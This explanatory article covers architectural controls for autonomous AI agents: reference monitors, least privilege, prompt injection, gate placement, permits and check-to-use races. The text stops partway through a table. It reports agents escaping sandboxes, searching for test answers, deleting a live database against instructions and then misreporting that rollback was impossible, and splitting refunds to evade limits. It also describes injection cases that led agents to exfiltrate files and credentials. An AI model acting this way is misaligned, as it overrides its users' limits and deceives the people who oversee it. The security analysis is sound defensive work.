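# Execution gating and multi-agent containment: architectural controls for autonomous AI agents

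## Agents, actions and the two kinds of architectural control

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses a step towards a goal, ordinary software carries it out, and the model chooses the next step based on the result. Agents write and run code, search company records, send messages and move money, often with nobody watching each step.

Execution gating and containment are two ways of controlling autonomous AI agents from outside the model. An execution gate checks a proposed action before it runs, then allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person or another system. Containment limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Both draw on computer security, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s developed ways to run programs without fully trusting them.

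### How text becomes an effect

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as deleting a file or paying a customer. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and uses a model to generate either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a function, a command or an external service, such as "issue refund, order 4471, 40 dollars", written in a format that software can parse. The harness runs the function or forwards the request to, say, a payment provider. It then adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next pass, and repeats the loop until the task is done.

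One instruction can lead an agent to take many actions. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a request to fix one bug leads the agent to read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a formatting error and run the tests once more. The model reasons at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one conversation turn.

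Conventional software always sits between the model's request and its effect, which is the resulting change or disclosure outside the model. A designer can put a check there. How much information the check has depends on the tool. A refund request contains an order number and an amount, which is nearly everything there is to know about it, while a request to run a program may have effects that its text does not reveal.

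A retailer might handle refunds with three agents that together propose 10,000 actions a day, or about one every nine seconds.

| Agent | Tools | A plausible harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Opens customer emails and attachments; writes a summary of each claim for Accounts | Passes on a stranger's instruction as if it were a customer's genuine claim |
| Accounts | Looks up orders and payment records; issues refunds | Pays a refund to the wrong person, or pays the same one twice |
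| Mailer | Reads the outcome of a case; sends emails to customers | Sends one customer's address and order history to somebody else |

Nobody needs to hack anything for these outcomes to occur. Each agent would be using a tool that the retailer gave it.

### Shaping behaviour and limiting it

The retailer could try to make the agents behave better by choosing a model with better training, writing stricter instructions into the prompt, or adding classifiers, which are models that score text or actions for signs of trouble. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says these measures "shape only what the agent tends to do", because models are probabilistic. Restrictions on the environment, such as isolated machines and network rules, set a hard limit on what the agent can reach.

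By the company's own figures, the first kind of control now stops most attacks, but some still succeed. On a benchmark of attacks that try to hijack an agent through its input, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 attempts, adapting each time. The second figure matters more to a retailer with a public email address, since an attacker can easily send a hundred emails.

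Anthropic also reports on a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent oversteps what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. As an illustration, if the same rates held for refunds and 100 of the day's 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would let about 17 of those through and block about 40 legitimate ones. Many businesses could accept that, but the classifier is a different kind of control from a rule that no refund above 200 dollars is issued without a signature.

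The two harder kinds of limit, gates and containment, fail in different situations. A gate checks one action and its details, so it can pass a refund of 40 dollars and stop one of 4,000, but only if someone has written a rule that distinguishes them. Containment does not require judging the particular action. If the machine on which Reader runs has no connection to the payment provider, Reader cannot pay anyone, whatever its reason for trying. But Accounts must be able to reach the payment system to do its job, so containment cannot stop it from sending the wrong customer a refund that it is entitled to issue.

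Anthropic says the purpose of containment is to cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. It says that better training has made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe the gate as a sequence of propose, decide and execute. The model picks an action from a finite list and fills in its parameters. A checker that contains no language model then evaluates a function σ(action, parameters, context), which returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes who is asking and in which session. If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call. Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no model output, however manipulated, can cause an action that σ denies. The theorem assumes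 that σ is correct and that every action passes through it. Given those assumptions, the theorem is close to true by definition, and nearly all the engineering work is in making them hold.

### The reference monitor

A study for the United States Air Force half a century earlier made the same two assumptions and a third. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed the threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access, so keeping outsiders out of the system would not help. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

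Anderson gave three requirements and a reason for each:

- The mechanism must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. The later name for this property is complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness somebody can assure, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works.

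He then applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell machine. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

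An agent's designer faces the same problem when a second language model acts as the gate. The model may catch a great deal, but nobody can analyse it completely, so it falls much further short of the third requirement than GCOS did. Anderson also listed limits of the reference monitor, which assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and protected their communications with the machine. A gate that cannot identify whether a request came from Accounts or Reader will apply the wrong rules even if its own code is correct.

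### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A monitor enforces whatever permissions people have granted, however broad. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard advice on granting them, the principle of least privilege. Each program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Mailer doesn't need to see payment records, so it should have no access to them.

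Least privilege reduces the damage, but a program can still misuse the privileges it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

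The user had no right to touch the billing file, and the compiler's code contained no error. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. He considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Narrowing the permission to the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records but left the statistics open to the same mistake.

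Hardy proposed using capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to an object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the company would give it a separate ticket for the statistics. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

Accounts is a deputy in this sense because it holds the retailer's authority to pay refunds and acts on claims that strangers have written.

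### The confinement problem

Even when the permissions are right and the gate enforces them, a program can still leak data that it legitimately received. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it reports nothing back to the program's owner. The customer can see a wrong answer, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Anthropic similarly observes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log records a successful, authorised call.

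Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three classes. Storage channels are files or other shared state that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, exist for another purpose but can carry extra information. The amount of the bill, for example, could encode a few bits of the data. Covert channels, such as the load the program puts on the machine, were never meant to carry information, but another program can measure that load.

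Forbidding the program to call any other program would close all these channels, but Lampson rejected that as impractical. His weaker rule is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. For the retailer, cutting Accounts off from the internet is pointless if it can write freely to Mailer and Mailer can write to anyone.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a customer's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. The older theory, by contrast, assumed that a program's instructions and its data were at least distinct. In prompt injection, someone exploits this mixing by placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow their instructions instead of its user's.

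The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's statement that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", the same kind of problem as Hardy's compiler.

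Bhattarai and Vu state this point as a theorem and sketch a proof. If a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of the text, an attacker could write text that the model will, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction. Labels such as "system message" do not help, because an attacker can type them too. The theorem rules out a guarantee against such attacks, but the probability could be one in two or one in a trillion, so the size of the risk has to be measured. The NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the impact, and considering not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

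The impact is worst when an agent combines untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world, which Bhattarai and Vu call the "Lethal Trifecta". In the refund system, Reader takes in the untrusted text, Accounts sees the private data and Mailer acts on the outside world. If each agent's output passes unchecked to the next, the system as a whole combines all three, even though Reader and Mailer look fairly harmless on their own.

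### Three sources of harm

Injection is one possible cause of harm, and Anthropic distinguishes three sources. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless. For example, a support manager with a backlog might tell Accounts to approve everything over the weekend.

The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that no one requested. Accounts might split a refund into smaller payments to get around a limit, because it judges the refund to be deserved. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece on escapes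 from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, finds no malicious intent in either case. A configuration error had exposed real systems to Anthropic's models, which treated those systems as part of the exercise.

The third source is the external attacker, who may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the surrounding software.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instruction, but the user entered it, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's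 environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing transfer.

Controls of that kind work whatever the cause of a harmful action. If the credentials are absent, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract them. These controls give much less protection against harm that the permissions allow. Bhattarai and Vu therefore limit their guarantee to what they call authorisation security, which excludes harm through authorised actions, such as a harmful email sent by someone with permission to send email. Similarly, if the retailer's policy lets the support manager approve every claim in the queue, a gate that enforces the policy perfectly will allow all of them to be paid.

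## Finding every route to an effect and placing the gate

A gate can check every action only if its designer knows every route by which the agent can cause an effect. The agent's tool list is a poor guide to these routes, because one general-purpose tool may do everything that the specific tools do.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent's tools and effects from the inside. Only 30% of the tools were visible at the start of a session, and the agent could load others later. But every effect in the inventory was already within reach, because the agent had a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Without the tools named for effects, the agent could still produce five of the ten effects through the shell. These figures come from one independent researcher and one agent, so the proportions may not apply to others. But removing a "delete file"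 tool does not prevent deletion by any agent that can type a delete command.

### Listing the routes

Suppose the retailer lets Accounts write and run short scripts, so that it can compare the day's refunds with the payment provider's records. Accounts then has at least eight kinds of route to an effect:

- Declared tools, such as "issue refund".
- The shell, which can copy, delete or send files without any tool made for the purpose.
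- Generated code, which can start other programs or call the payment provider directly.
- The network, including internal services that trust any request from the company's own machines.
- Stored credentials. A payment key left in a file lets Accounts pay a refund without using the refund tool.
- Configuration files that determine which tools Accounts has or which commands the harness runs.
- Scheduled jobs, which can run a script after the session has ended.
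- Software and people that act on its output. If a nightly program pays every line of a spreadsheet, an agent that can add a line can make a payment.

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes a July 2025 incident at SaaStr, an events and media business for software founders. A coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent's route to the database was a stored credential that opened both the development and live systems, so the instruction was the only barrier.

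Some routes lead back to the agent itself. Anthropic warns that hostile text in an agent's saved memory, instruction files or working folders loads again each time the agent starts. Takashita counted six channels through which the coding agent could carry something into its next session. None of them used the network, so disconnecting the machine would not have closed any.

For each route, the designer can record where the gate checks it and how to confirm that the alternatives fail. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) does this for files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories and memory, but its guarantee excludes any route that a deployment leaves unchecked. *Metis* (2026) argues that a gate must report which paths it covers, because an agent can often produce the same effect through tools that face different checks.

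Such lists are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim to cover 100% of 123 paths. Its newer count finds full coverage of the agent's tools, but six of the 21 system calls open to ordinary programs have no check. (A system call is a basic request to the operating system, such as opening a file.)

Software can do part of the search. Takashita wrote down which parts of a trading application were allowed to reach which others, then had a program compare these rules with the calls the code could make. The comparison found all eight holes he had planted, while the existing test, which searched for forbidden strings, found two. He chose the holes himself, so the result does not show how many real ones either method would find.

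### A route that opened before the gate

When a developer opens a folder in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it asks whether they trust the folder. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three vulnerabilities in which configuration files caused code to run before the user had agreed to anything.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file defines a hook, a command the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, so the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. The other cases had the same structure.

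A gate on tool calls would not have helped, because the model had not yet proposed an action. Anthropic's fix in each case was to read and run the project's configuration only after the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine with as much suspicion as a request from the internet. Even with the fix, a hostile folder's hooks run if the user trusts the folder.

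### Sorting effects by what they could cost

UT Austin's lecture sorts effects into five classes by consequence and reversibility, and the class determines the control. Agents may read material and make local, reversible changes automatically. If they change something shared but reversible, such as a draft, they should notify people. Emails, published grades and other consequential outside effects need a person to approve the exact action. Destructive actions need two people or an emergency procedure.

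Applied to the refund agents, with a column for who bears the harm, the classes might look like this:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Likely size if wrong | Who bears it | Default control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts looks up an order | Nothing to undo, unless the data leaks | One customer's record | The customer | Allow and log |
| Mailer saves a draft email | Yes | Negligible | Nobody | Allow |
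| Accounts refunds 40 dollars | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates | 40 dollars, multiplied if the error repeats | The retailer | Allow within a daily total |
| Accounts refunds 4,000 dollars | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates | 4,000 dollars | The retailer | A person approves |
| Mailer sends an order history | No | One customer's privacy, perhaps safety | The customer | Check the recipient against the order; a person approves exceptions |
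| Accounts deletes payment records | Only from a backup | Every customer's records | The retailer and its customers | Remove the access |

Sorting by money alone would put the misdirected email near the bottom, although nobody can recall it and the person harmed had no say in the risk. Small refunds also add up, since an error repeated across 3,000 refunds of $40 in a day would cost $120,000.

Some systems calculate the class automatically. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, use this risk score on a platform that manages chains of businesses:

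R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × boundary + 0.15 × failures

"Operation" is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change and 0.7 for a batch of changes. "Objects" is the number of affected records, scaled between 0 and 1. "Boundary" is 1 if the task crosses between brands or locations and 0 otherwise, and "failures" is the failure rate of similar tasks over the past 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 tasks labelled by experts.

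A single refund with no recent failures scores about 0.1, whether it is for $40 or $4,000, because the formula includes neither the amount nor who would bear the loss. A retailer would have to add both to the formula.

### Five places for a gate

A designer can put a gate at five points between the model's request and the effect.

| Place | Information available | What avoids it | Cost of installing it |
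|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool call, the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory | Programs that a tool starts; tools that someone adds without the check | Changes to the agent's code, with upkeep as the framework changes |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name and its parameters in a known format | Shell commands, local files, direct web requests and database connections | A new address for the tools, and network rules that force traffic through it |
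| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and connections made, including by child processes | Effects inside a remote service; code running on another machine | Privileged access to the host, and specialist work on the rules |
| Network | Destination and volume, and the content if a proxy decrypts it | Damage on the local machine; misuse of a permitted destination | A single exit for traffic, and a list of permitted destinations |
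| Receiving service | The request, the account behind it and the service's own records | Misuse of a valid credential; effects on other systems | Cooperation from each service's operator |

The rows for the harness, gateway and operating system largely follow *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification supported by design arguments rather than tests.

A gate in the harness has the most context for checking whether an action fits the user's request, but it is also the easiest to bypass. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that in many current agents the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain, with no protected boundary between them. Code the agent runs may then be able to alter the gate, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. UT Austin adds that the harness's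 permission rules don't apply when a company's own program calls an outside service, because the program makes no tool call.

A tool gateway is a separate server that receives each tool call and forwards the permitted ones. Many agents already reach tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which makes a gateway fairly easy to insert. Pan and Hou's gateway checks the format of the call, the user's permissions, the part of the business the call affects and its risk score. It then checks for duplicates, executes the call and logs the result. The duplicate check would stop Accounts from issuing the same refund twice after a timeout.

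Pan and Hou's claim that bypassing their gateway is "architecturally impossible" can hold only while the agent has no shell, network connection or credential that lets it bypass the gateway. Errico accordingly lists direct web requests, database connections and shell commands as outside a gateway's coverage.

A gate in the operating system covers programs no matter how the agent starts them. In Linux, developers can build one with eBPF, a mechanism for attaching small checking programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent could evade the gate by compromising the kernel or by running code on a machine without the gate. The kernel also has no access to the user's request, so Errico recommends this gate as a backstop for one that has more context.

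A network gate works well for destinations an agent never needs, but a permitted destination may offer many functions. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which must contact Anthropic's servers to work. A hostile file in a user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network gate allowed the transfer because the address was on its list.

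The receiving servers could not easily have stopped the transfer either, because a request from Cowork looked like one from any other customer's program. Anthropic fixed this inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. A proxy there now rejects any request to Anthropic's servers without the machine's own session token.

A receiving service is better placed to enforce rules about its own records. For example, a payment provider can refuse a second refund on an order whether the request comes from a tool, a script or someone using a stolen key.

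### The gap between a call and its meaning

Suppose Accounts asks to run a script called reconcile.py. A tool gateway receives the script's name and perhaps its text. The text may not show what the script will do, because the script can load other files or start a program that Accounts wrote earlier.

The operating system has the opposite problem. It can record that the script opens the order file, reads a key, connects to the payment provider and sends two kilobytes of encrypted data, but either a request for the day's totals or an instruction to pay fifty refunds could produce that record. *AgenticOS* (2026) observes that individual system calls are neutral but extremely powerful in combination. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds that a file write looks the same at this level whether legitimate reasoning or a poisoned memory entry led to it.

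*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) measured how much tool-call gates miss. It took 38 rules, like "run tests before committing", from the instruction files of 15 software projects. A coding agent produced three violations of each rule. One used a tool call directly, one moved the forbidden action into a script, and one hid it behind a harmless-looking file.

Three tool-level gates detected 34 to 40% of the 114 violations and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, the Linux kernel gate that Zheng and colleagues built, detected 77%. The researchers designed the test around indirect routes, so it demonstrates the gap but doesn't measure how often agents take such routes in ordinary work. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by 6.5%.

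After ActPlane detected a violation, the agent went on to comply with the rule in 98% of cases when ActPlane explained the refusal, but in only 31% when it returned a bare error code, as operating systems usually do. ActPlane detected about as many violations either way.

Even a perfect kernel gate would leave many rules unenforced. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules from 64 projects and found that ActPlane's kernel checks could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, such as code style, and 17% concerned reasoning or communication.

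*AgentKernel* proposes joining the two levels. One check uses the agent's identity, the origin of its input and what the tool declares it needs to compute a list of what the call may access. The kernel then enforces that list on the tool's process. For reconcile.py, the list might allow reading the order file and writing one report, with no network connections.

Then nobody has to work out everything the script might do. If it tries to pay a refund, it cannot reach the provider, so Accounts has to use the refund tool, where the gateway can read the amount. Standard Linux restrictions cannot express every useful limit of this kind. *ContractWarden* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks outgoing data only after a program has read a certain file, even if the data passes through an intermediate file first.

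Some effects still get through. In a second test, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempted it to act unsafely. Without ActPlane, the agent did so in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The remaining 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside another service through paths that the kernel checks did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

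A receiving service with its own checks might catch some of those 28. But a refund for a false claim can pass all five gates. The harness receives a plausible request from Reader, the gateway receives a well-formed call, and the operating system and network carry an ordinary connection to the payment provider. The provider checks the order, which is real and eligible for a refund. None of the gates has information showing that the customer received the parcel.

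### What agent frameworks provide

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software kit that supplies the harness. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited three frameworks (LangChain Agents, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK) using official documentation, source code and published security studies. Two raters scored each framework on six controls, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

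None of the frameworks had any of the six controls switched on by default. "Optional" in the table means that a developer must configure the control.

| Control | LangChain Agents | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate between planning and execution | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on each session's tools, parameters and rates | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Checks on writes to memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
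| Checks wherever data passes between stages | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Authenticated messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Some of the "optional" marks are generous. LangChain earned one for monitoring because it records what an agent does, although it does not detect anomalies. OpenAI's kit was marked down for memory, which is arguably harsh because it had no built-in memory to protect. The audit describes the frameworks at one point in time and scores whether a control exists, not how well it works.

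Hossain and colleagues then tested two of the missing controls on a simulated LangChain agent that decided welfare claims. They sent it 100 prompts designed to make it read files outside its folder, call unauthorised services or change protected files. All 100 succeeded without a gate and none with one. The gate, a short program that checked each call against a list of permitted tools and folders, took about 0.13 milliseconds per call.

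In the other test, one false policy note in the agent's memory caused it to reject every later claim from eligible applicants in a chosen region. A filter on memory writes removed the effect. Both attacks and both defences gave the same results with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o as with the small model used in the first tests.

The results are a good reason to switch such controls on by default, because the defences added little overhead and the models did not resist the attacks on their own. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because Hossain and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences. They also acknowledge that rewording could defeat their memory filter, which looks for set phrases.

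### Official guidance on access and privilege

Government agencies have also called for secure defaults. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

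Its main requests on access and privilege are specific:

- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that is not on it.
- Limit each agent to the minimum privileges for its task, with credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Check identity and authorisation at every request, through a central decision point, instead of once at startup.
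- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need.
- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record.
- Keep agents with different functions separate, and give them no write access to logs.

The agencies also ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for high-impact ones. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

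The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may be further than most businesses want to go. A strict reading would rule out Accounts, which handles payment records and moves money.

An example in the guidance resembles the retailer's system. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information, and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on permissions that the system granted at startup, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

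## Authorising a single action before it runs

A gate that checks every request, as the agencies recommend, must also make sure that the action that runs is the one it checked. The facts behind a decision can change before the action runs, and an agent may try to use one approval twice. Several recent designs handle these problems in much the same way. The model proposes an action, the harness converts it to a standard form, and a checker decides whether it may run. If so, the checker issues a permit, a separate program called an adapter uses it to carry out the action, and the system keeps a record.

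### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that a $40 lamp from order 4471 arrived broken, and Reader passes the claim to Accounts. The model in Accounts requests a refund, but the request is only a proposal because the model has no payment key.

The Command Gate, Bhattarai and Vu's propose-decide-execute design, lets the model propose only actions from a finite set. One such action could be "issue refund", which might take an order number, an amount and a recipient. The model never writes a raw call to the payment provider, so it cannot request an unlisted operation, such as changing a customer's bank details. Adding "run script" to the set would undo much of this benefit.

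The next step is to put the proposal into a standard form, because the same refund could arrive with its fields in a different order, with "40.00" instead of "40", or under a different tool name with the same meaning. A rule written for one version may miss the others. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that converts every proposal into fixed fields for the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. It sorts the fields, fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with terms from a set vocabulary and drops the model's explanation. It then computes a digest of the result, which is a short string produced by a hash function. The same text always gives the same digest, and finding two different texts with the same digest is infeasible.

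In Fatmi's example, three differently written requests to send one email produce the same digest. One has a stray space at the end of the message, which the conversion removes. Removing it is harmless in an email, but a space can change the meaning of a shell command. If the conversion treats two different actions as equivalent, a permit for one will also work for the other, so somebody has to carefully write the equivalence rules for each tool.

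*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that every value affecting the outcome must be final before the check. "Refund the customer's usual card" is not ready for the check, because another program would choose the card later.

The checker then evaluates a decision function, which Fatmi writes as:

B(A, P, S) → {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

A is the action in standard form, P is the policy and S is the current state, such as the order's payment history and the day's refund total. DEFER suspends the action until a person approves it or more information arrives. The function contains no language model, and the same inputs always give the same result. S must therefore contain all the relevant facts before the check starts, since a checker that looked up a balance partway through could give different results for the same inputs.

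Persuasive wording in a customer's email cannot sway such a checker, but a false claim will still pass if the policy accepts Reader's summary as evidence that the lamp was broken.

UT Austin's lecture divides the decision into four questions. Does the request have the right format? Do the things it names exist? May this agent take this action? If a person must approve, did they approve this exact action? A refund request for an order that does not exist would pass the first check and fail the second. The lamp's order is real, has no earlier refund and cost $65 in total, and the policy allows refunds of up to $200 without a signature, so the checker permits the refund.

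### The permit

The permit carries the decision to the adapter. The checker signs the permit so that nobody can forge it. The fields below combine those in Fatmi's design, the profile by Wu and colleagues, and UT Austin's lecture. The values are invented.

| Field | Value for the lamp | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the action | 7c1e…, from "refund, order 4471, $40, original card" | Accounts gets a permit for $40 and uses it for $400 |
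| Agent | Accounts | Another agent uses a copied permit |
| Policy version | 12 | The permit remains valid after the retailer tightens its rules |
| State version | Order 4471, revision 3 | The refund goes out although the order has changed |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Somebody uses a forgotten permit next week |
| Single-use number | 90317 | One permit pays the customer twice |

The adapter is the only component that holds the payment key. If Accounts also had the key, it could skip this procedure and pay the refund directly. The adapter computes the digest of the request it received, compares it with the one in the permit and checks the other fields. It then marks number 90317 as used and sends the payment.

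Suppose a bug or a hostile attachment changes the amount to $400 after the checker has issued the permit. The adapter computes the digest of the altered request and gets, say, b902…, which does not match 7c1e…, so it refuses the request. The same happens if the amount stays at $40 but the recipient changes to a different card. The adapter does not have to check whether $400 is reasonable or whose card it is.

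Accounts could submit the $400 refund as a new proposal, and the checker would deny it because the order cost only $65. But if the model had chosen the wrong card from the start, the digest would match, and only a rule about recipients could stop the payment.

How much the state version covers has to be chosen carefully. Wu and colleagues require the policy version, the evidence and the recorded context to be identical when the adapter uses the permit. In their worked example, a transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency, the context includes the version of the account's ledger, so any change to the ledger would invalidate the permit. The retailer's agents propose about 100 actions in 15 minutes. If each one changed a shared state version, almost every permit not used within a few seconds would fail. Using only the version of order 4471 avoids this, but it doesn't protect a limit that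 many orders share.

### The record

Fatmi's record of each decision contains a sequence number, the digests of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous record. Altering or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes, so tampering can be detected but not prevented. The log is also reliable only if the software wrote it correctly.

The retailer can use these records to check how a stricter policy would have changed last month's refunds, without running the agents again. To do this, it must keep the actions and states themselves, because it can't recover them from their digests.

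A record of the decision does not show what happened next, so UT Austin recommends a separate receipt for each effect. The receipt should contain the identifiers that the outside service returned and a comparison of the expected and observed results. In the SaaStr incident, the agent that had erased the database claimed that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. UT Austin notes that the agent's own account was the only record.

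### The interval between check and use

Some time always passes between the check and the payment, however quickly the adapter acts. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to transfer money from a shared account. The policy engine correctly allows the transfer based on the balance it checks, but another transaction reduces the balance before the money leaves.

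Fernandez proves that a system that decides and executes in separate steps cannot rule out executing an action that has become impermissible since it was checked. In the proof, the system checks an action in state s, where it is permissible. An outside event then changes s to s*, where the action is not permissible, and the system executes it. A more detailed policy does not help, because the policy already gives the right answer for s. Checking again immediately before execution shortens the interval in which this can happen but does not eliminate it.

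The theorem assumes that outside events can occur at the worst possible moment. If nothing else can change the state, there is no problem, and the theorem does not estimate how often the problem arises in practice. There is little evidence on this, and a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on this kind of flaw in agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tested 66 tasks and tried three defences together: rewriting prompts, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. The share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The other paper found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans a click and before it clicks.

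Two permits can also each be valid but break a rule together. Suppose the retailer limits refunds to $5,000 a day and has paid $4,900 when two $80 claims arrive at the same moment. For each claim, the checker adds $80 to $4,900, gets $4,980 and issues a permit. The permits have different digests and single-use numbers, so the adapter accepts both, and the day's total reaches $5,060. This could happen in Fatmi's implementation because, according to its notes, the software updates spending totals only after it has permitted an action.

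There are four common remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the two $80 refunds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
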